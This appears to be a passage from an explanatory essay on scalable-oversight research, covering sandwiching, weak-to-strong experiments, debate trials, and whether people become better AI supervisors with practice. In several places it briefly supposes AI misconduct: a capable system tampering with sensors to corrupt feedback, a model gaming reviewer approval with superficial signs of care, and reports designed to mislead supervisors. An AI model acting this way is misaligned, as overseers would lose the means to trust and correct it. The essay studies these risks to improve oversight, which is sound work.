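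A difference in the tasks explains the apparent contradiction between this result and the August finding that human directions made no difference. In August, people had already chosen the benchmarks, and the agents only had to raise the scores. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the agent had to decide what was worth measuring, and human direction helped with that decision.

The evidence is thin, because the version without direction was a single run on a subject the agent had picked. The detailed version also included better sources, so the instructions may not account for the whole difference. Muse Spark also judged the quality of its own benchmarks. Li and colleagues expect the results to change as models improve.

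### What each study asked of its human judges

People's part in these studies ranged from choosing a measure to judging a whole paper.

| Study | What people set | What scored the work | What people had to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | The problem, PGR as the measure, vague starting points | A server with the correct answers | Whether a high score was honest and would carry over to other tasks |
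| Chen and colleagues | The ten behaviours, the benchmarks, the rules | Benchmarks and simulated conversations | Whether the benchmarks were sound, and how far to trust the AI monitors |
| Kirgis and colleagues | The research question and the budget | The original papers' authors | Whether the evidence supported the paper's conclusions |
| Li and colleagues | From nothing to a full specification | Other models' scores and AI judges | What was worth measuring, and how |

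Only the reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study had to decide whether a piece of research was right without a score. They were also the best prepared, and they understood the subject better than the agents did. In the April experiment, people checked methods they hadn't thought of but could follow once they saw them. None of the four studies had people supervise research that they could not have judged on their own.

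Careful review is also slow. Kirgis and colleagues needed days of an expert's time for each paper, which is why they studied only two. Even at one day each, reviewing the 1,601 methods from the August study would take one person more than six working years. That study instead left most of the checking to benchmarks and AI monitors, which was possible only because its problems already had benchmarks.

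## Do the people who run these experiments become better supervisors?

People get better at many things by doing them, so supervising today's models might prepare people to supervise stronger ones. Cotra made this argument when she proposed sandwiching in 2021. Whether she was right depends largely on how people in the experiments discover their mistakes and whether what they learn applies to a different model and task.

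### The case for practice

Cotra's proposal was about narrowly superhuman models, which could outperform some group of people at a particular task. In her medical example, the language model GPT-3 tended to imitate strangers on the internet even where it probably had the information to give better advice. Getting its best advice would be a small version of supervising a system with more knowledge than any human. She called this "a promising form of practice", provided that researchers looked for methods that would also work in other fields and with much larger models. A team that used its own medical knowledge to correct GPT-3 would improve the advice without practising such a method.

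Engineers make much of their progress by building prototypes and improving them, and Cotra wanted alignment research to work the same way. If many researchers did this work, they would also be more likely to find serious problems while there was time to study them and models were still too weak to cause a catastrophe.

She expected researchers to learn many practical details, such as which people make good judges, how much training they need, how to word the questions and how to combine several people's answers. Her example was a 2020 OpenAI project that trained a model to write better summaries of Reddit posts than the posters had written themselves. The workers could still judge these summaries, but the team got more out of their judgements by training them, giving them feedback and asking easier questions. The next step would be to do the same where the workers couldn't judge the results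 unaided.

Cotra also hoped the work would produce more helpful AI assistants and test possible long-term solutions, but neither requires anyone to become a better supervisor. Bowman and colleagues were more cautious about the experience itself, which they said would cover many of the challenges but not all. Their trial left out a major challenge because participants saw the correct answer after each question.

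### Objections and replies

Cotra showed a draft to Evan Hubinger and Eliezer Yudkowsky, then both at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Hubinger worried that most of the effort would go into engineering, because getting good medical advice from GPT-3 would take a lot of work specific to medicine. He wanted researchers to work directly on getting models to share everything they know instead. He also thought the practical know-how would probably develop anyway.

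Cotra replied that usefulness was only a check that researchers had picked a hard enough problem, and that they should skip turning the model into a product. She agreed that much of the know-how would come eventually, but thought a deliberate effort could produce it sooner. She also feared that a call to make models honest would lead people to fix errors anyone could notice. Hubinger found this last point persuasive, though he still expected a lot of useless product engineering.

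Yudkowsky agreed with Cotra about prototypes and meeting problems early. But he thought the main problem was that nobody knew where GPT-3's medical knowledge was stored or how to make the model use it. He had more hope for methods for looking inside a model than for better ways of training it from outside.

He did see a use for sandwiching. Researchers could try to build a system that doesn't fool people who are easy to fool, then have people who are harder to fool check whether the researchers succeeded. But he warned that the check works only if researchers don't make too many attempts and the system isn't too capable.

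Yudkowsky was more critical of applying the experiment's results to the real problem. Cotra had suggested that a method that worked for people of several ability levels would probably keep working when models overtook the best experts. Yudkowsky pointed out that a stronger AI might be able to model human psychology in detail, or might search much harder for answers that people accept. It might also change its surroundings so much that its work no longer resembled the tests. He wanted researchers who reported a success to state that their method might fail under such conditions.

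A commenter on the published proposal raised a different objection. In the commenter's example, somebody asks an AI system to design a fusion power generator and approves the design because it looks good, without thinking to ask whether the generator could be turned into a bomb. The commenter thought that any project that judged its success entirely by human feedback was doomed, and that such projects would also produce the most impressive demonstrations, because their results are optimised to look good.

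The commenter made an exception for sandwiching because experts judge the result, but said the experts and their data must stay out of the training completely. Cotra agreed and said she should have emphasised this more.

They disagreed about how much practice would help. The commenter gave an 80% chance that solving sandwiching in a way that worked across fields would require major conceptual progress, because people had faced similar problems for centuries. For example, a business owner who knows no law has to get a good contract from a lawyer who doesn't know exactly what the owner wants. Even with a well-meaning lawyer, an owner who is also a legal expert usually ends up with a better contract.

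Cotra replied that few people had worked on the AI version, so nobody knew how hard it was, and that attempts to solve it might lead to conceptual progress. Unlike a business owner, AI researchers can also repeat the same conversation a thousand times, or retrain the model and try again. Still, the example is a good reason to doubt that experience alone teaches people to supervise experts.

In a later post, Cotra described how simple training strategies could end in an AI takeover. When a reader asked whether she had given up on sandwiching, she said she was still fairly optimistic. She explained that the post deliberately considered naive strategies, and that careful versions of debate and similar methods might make a significant difference, which sandwiching could test. Her reply defends sandwiching as a way to test methods, and it could serve that purpose even if nobody became a better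 supervisor by taking part.

### Who practises what

Participants in a sandwiching trial practise judging, while the researchers practise setting up conditions in which other people can judge. Cotra expected the researchers' daily work to mix software engineering, machine learning, dealing with contractors and common-sense problem-solving. Michael and colleagues took nearly a year to go from their first pilots to final results because the design, engineering and logistics were so complicated. Six members of their research team also debated and judged in the study, so they got both kinds of practice.

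The researchers' experience may be closer to what an AI company will need. A company that has to supervise research no single person can judge will need someone to choose the reviewers, decide what they see and combine their verdicts. Running a sandwiching trial is good preparation for much of this, but the researchers have an answer key, so they don't have to decide whether to trust their reviewers without one.

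When a language model replaces the human judge, as in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, nobody practises judging. The researchers learn how models judge, but people may judge differently. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people and models on claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Model judges showed no comparable gain in most settings. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, although that drop was not statistically significant. Researchers who had tested only Sonnet 4 might have concluded that the debates were useless.

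In weak-to-strong experiments, researchers practise choosing training methods and use the PGR after each run to measure how well they chose. They don't supervise the student or its answers.

### When experience produces skill

Psychologists have studied when experience makes people's judgement better and when it only makes them more confident. Daniel Kahneman was known for research on errors in judgement, and Gary Klein for research on the skill of firefighters and other professionals. They wrote a paper together expecting to disagree, and found that they mostly agreed. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), conclude that skilled intuition has two requirements:

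- The situation must contain valid cues, meaning signs that are reliably connected with what the person is trying to judge.
- The person must have enough opportunity to learn those cues.

Larrick and Feiler add in *Expertise in Decision Making* that the feedback must be immediate and accurate, which is possible only if the task is predictable.

Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both requirements. Some of them could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers interviewed them about particular cases and identified the signs they were using, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. They then built a training programme to teach new nurses these signs.

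By contrast, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts' long-term forecasts of political events were no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein think the task was impossible because large historical developments are too complex to forecast, so there were no cues that the experts could have learned to read with practice.

Experience can also teach people the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he was infecting them himself. Each new case seemed to confirm his intuition.

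People who train AI systems on their own approval could make a similar mistake. Suppose a reviewer believes that careful researchers always list limitations, and gives higher ratings to reports that include them. The model learns to add limitations to every report, whether or not it has been careful. The reviewer sees more reports that look careful and concludes that the training is working.

### Feedback in the experiments and in the real task

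The people in these experiments make different decisions from each other, but all of them can find out fairly quickly whether they were right.

| Person | Decision | How they learn of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Participant in a sandwiching trial | Whether to believe an answer | The answer key or the experts, if the researchers pass on the result |
| Researcher running the trial | Which task, judges and procedure to use | The participants' scores |
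| Researcher running a weak-to-strong experiment | Which training method to use | The PGR |
| Supervisor of superhuman research | Whether the research supports its conclusion | Possibly only after it has caused harm |

This makes the experiments good for learning, but it also lets people rely on feedback they won't have later. If the researchers remove the feedback, the experiment becomes more realistic, but the participants probably learn less from it.

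Cotra considered training AI systems on the eventual results of their decisions and thought it would only postpone the problem, because a sufficiently capable system could tamper with the cameras and sensors that people use to measure results. The same tampering would corrupt the feedback if human supervisors of superhuman systems were trained on the results of their own decisions.

The cues that judges learn to use may not carry over either. Khan and colleagues surveyed their human judges, and 81% of the 16 who replied said they mostly relied on quotations. This was sensible when software had verified the quotations, but a judge who relies on them learns little about assessing an argument that no quotation can settle.

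Participants in Bowman and colleagues' trial learned to trust their assistant's facts and distrust its arithmetic. That cue was useful for a particular model in 2022, but it would mislead them with a later model that is good at arithmetic and makes subtler mistakes. A supervisor of AI systems may have to learn new cues with every model, unlike a fire officer, whose experience stays useful because fires behave much as they did twenty years ago.

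Researchers who design the experiments get numerical feedback, which ought to help, but statistical experience doesn't guarantee good judgement. In 1969, Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked experienced methodologists and statisticians, including two who had written statistics textbooks, how large a sample they would use in various studies. The experts chose poorly when they followed their intuition, even though they knew the relevant rules. Kahneman and Tversky recommended calculating the sample size instead.

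AI researchers' intuitions can be just as unreliable. The experts in the 2025 study of research predictions did about as well as guessing. They presumably had plenty of research experience, but they may not have made many such predictions and checked them. Researchers could get this practice with little extra effort by writing down what they expect before each weak-to-strong run and comparing it with the PGR.

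### Have the judges improved?

The most direct evidence comes from Bowman and colleagues' trial. Their questions covered such varied subjects that seeing the answers was unlikely to help participants with later questions, so any improvement would have come mainly from learning to work with the assistant. Five of the eight participants in the results did better on the second half of the assisted questions than on the first, and the average gain was 0.7 points.

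This is weak evidence in either direction. The eight participants gave only 400 answers in each half, so chance alone could easily move the difference by 3 points. A real gain of 5 points or a small decline could have gone unnoticed. The participants may also have learned most of what they could in the first few questions, which a comparison of halves would largely miss. Their notes describe many techniques they found useful, but not how much each one improved their accuracy.

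Michael and colleagues also told judges the correct answer after each session so that they could adjust their strategies. Accuracy varied considerably among the judges. The best two were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged between them, compared with 84% for the whole group. This suggests that some people are much better at judging debates than others, but luck probably explains part of the difference, and the result isn't evidence that practice made the judges better.

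If the best judges really are more skilled, researchers could study them the way they studied the nurses. They could ask the judges about particular debates, work out which signs the judges noticed, and test whether other people judge better after learning those signs. This could turn a few people's experience into training for many others, which is roughly what Cotra hoped practice would produce.

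Some mistakes may be preventable without better judges. Judges had stopped too early in a third of the debates they got wrong, either after a single round or immediately after changing their minds. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring another round in these situations. A company could adopt this rule without giving its reviewers more practice.

Kahneman and Klein describe a more striking example of a procedure that improves on human judgement. In a 1970 study, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians diagnose 861 patients from the results of a personality test. He then fitted a simple formula to each clinician's diagnoses. On new patients, almost every formula was more accurate than the clinician it imitated.

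This is similar to weak-to-strong generalization but predates it. The formulas removed the clinicians' inconsistency but not any mistakes they made consistently. If supervisors' mistakes are mostly inconsistent, a model trained on their judgements may help more than years of practice.

Carro and colleagues' experiments, though large, can't show whether judges learn over time, because each person judged only one debate. No published study appears to have tested whether people who run or take part in sandwiching or weak-to-strong experiments later supervise other AI systems better than people who don't. The claim that this experience helps rests on analogies with other kinds of practice.

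### Learning to be too confident

Practice may increase people's confidence faster than their skill. Kahneman experienced this when he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. After watching and interviewing a candidate, he felt sure he knew how well the person would do. Statistics from the officer school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt just as certain about the next candidate. So accurate feedback doesn't always cure overconfidence, particularly when it comes as a statistic and each case still feels clear.

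According to Kahneman and Klein, confidence often depends on how consistent the evidence is rather than how good it is. They warn that people tend to be too confident when their evidence is flimsy and redundant. This is a serious problem for anyone weighing ten safety papers that share an untested assumption, because each new paper makes the conclusion feel more certain.

AI assistance can make people worse supervisors through automation bias. Bowman and colleagues cite a 2021 study of human-AI teams by Bansal and others, which found that simple explanations from an AI system led people to trust it too much and reduced the team's performance. Teams also did worse when people saw the system's answer before trying the problem themselves.

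Several of Bowman and colleagues' participants seem to have learned on their own to ask the assistant for individual facts and definitions before asking for help with the whole question. They got better results this way, and one said it stopped them from being primed to believe a false answer. Reviewers of AI research could similarly write down what would convince them before they read the agent's conclusions.

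Bowman and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between how confident people were and how often they were right. When people had the assistant, the error rose from 6 to 12 points on the exam questions but fell from 17 to 7 on the stories. One likely reason is that participants could search the story for the assistant's quotations, but often had no way to check its claims about an unfamiliar exam subject. Supervisors of superhuman research would often be unable to check an assistant's claims either.

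Michael and colleagues used a scoring rule to discourage overconfidence. For each session, the judge's score was:

score = log₂(probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05 × number of times the judge continued

A judge who ends the session at once with 50% on each answer scores −1. Before the penalty for continuing, a judge who is right 74% of the time averages about −0.83 if they always report 74% confidence. If they always report 99%, they average about −1.74, because each mistake loses them more than 6 points.

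Judges of human debates averaged −0.89, slightly better than the coin flip. After consultancies with people, they averaged −1.24, even though they were right 74% of the time. The penalty for continuing accounts for only about 0.2 of this, so without it their average would still have been slightly below −1. They had gained information but were too confident in it. In all the settings, judges were overconfident when they claimed to be at least 90% sure.

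Training might reduce this problem. Bowman and colleagues expect that practice in matching confidence to accuracy would have improved their participants' results, and Michael and colleagues recommend it for future judges, along with continuous feedback. The practice would need questions with known answers, but it might still help with other questions if people learned how unreliable their feeling of certainty is. But they might only learn how often they are right about exam questions and stories, then be just as confident about research where they are wrong much more often.

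### Carrying the skill over to a new task

Professionals are often skilled at one part of their job and poor at another, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. For example, weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. Auditors may be good at assessing hard figures such as unpaid invoices but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Similarly, a supervisor with a lot of practice finding honest mistakes in an agent's work might still be bad at recognising a report designed to mislead.

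So a supervisor's score on practised tasks may be a poor predictor of how they will do on a new one. Bowman and colleagues planned to address part of this problem in later work by letting participants practise on one task and testing them on another. Participants could learn from correct answers during practice, but would have to decide for themselves when their method was reliable enough for the real test.

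Carro and colleagues ran a related test, but of people's beliefs rather than their skill at judging. After a debate about one claim, some participants answered a question about a different claim on the same general topic. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which the researchers describe as the benefit carrying over, but the difference was far from statistically significant. Even a clear improvement would have shown only that people had learned something about the topic, which doesn't mean they would be better at judging a debate about a different topic.

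Kahneman and Klein say that genuine experts can recognise when a situation is unlike those they have met before. This may be the most useful skill for a supervisor to practise, since new AI systems will probably make mistakes that older ones didn't. Trials could include questions on which the assistant's help is known to be worthless, and reward participants for saying they can't judge the answer. Most of the sandwiching and debate studies required participants to choose an answer, although some let them report low confidence.

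Researchers could test Cotra's argument by randomly assigning people to two groups. One group would spend several weeks supervising models on a range of tasks and learning from the results, while the other spent the same time on ordinary research. Both would then supervise a new model on an unfamiliar kind of task, without seeing any correct answers until the end. If practice helps, the first group should accept fewer wrong answers and be less confident in the ones they do accept. Researchers could also compare people who have run these experiments with equally experienced colleagues who haven't, by asking each to design a review procedure and counting the planted errors it catches.
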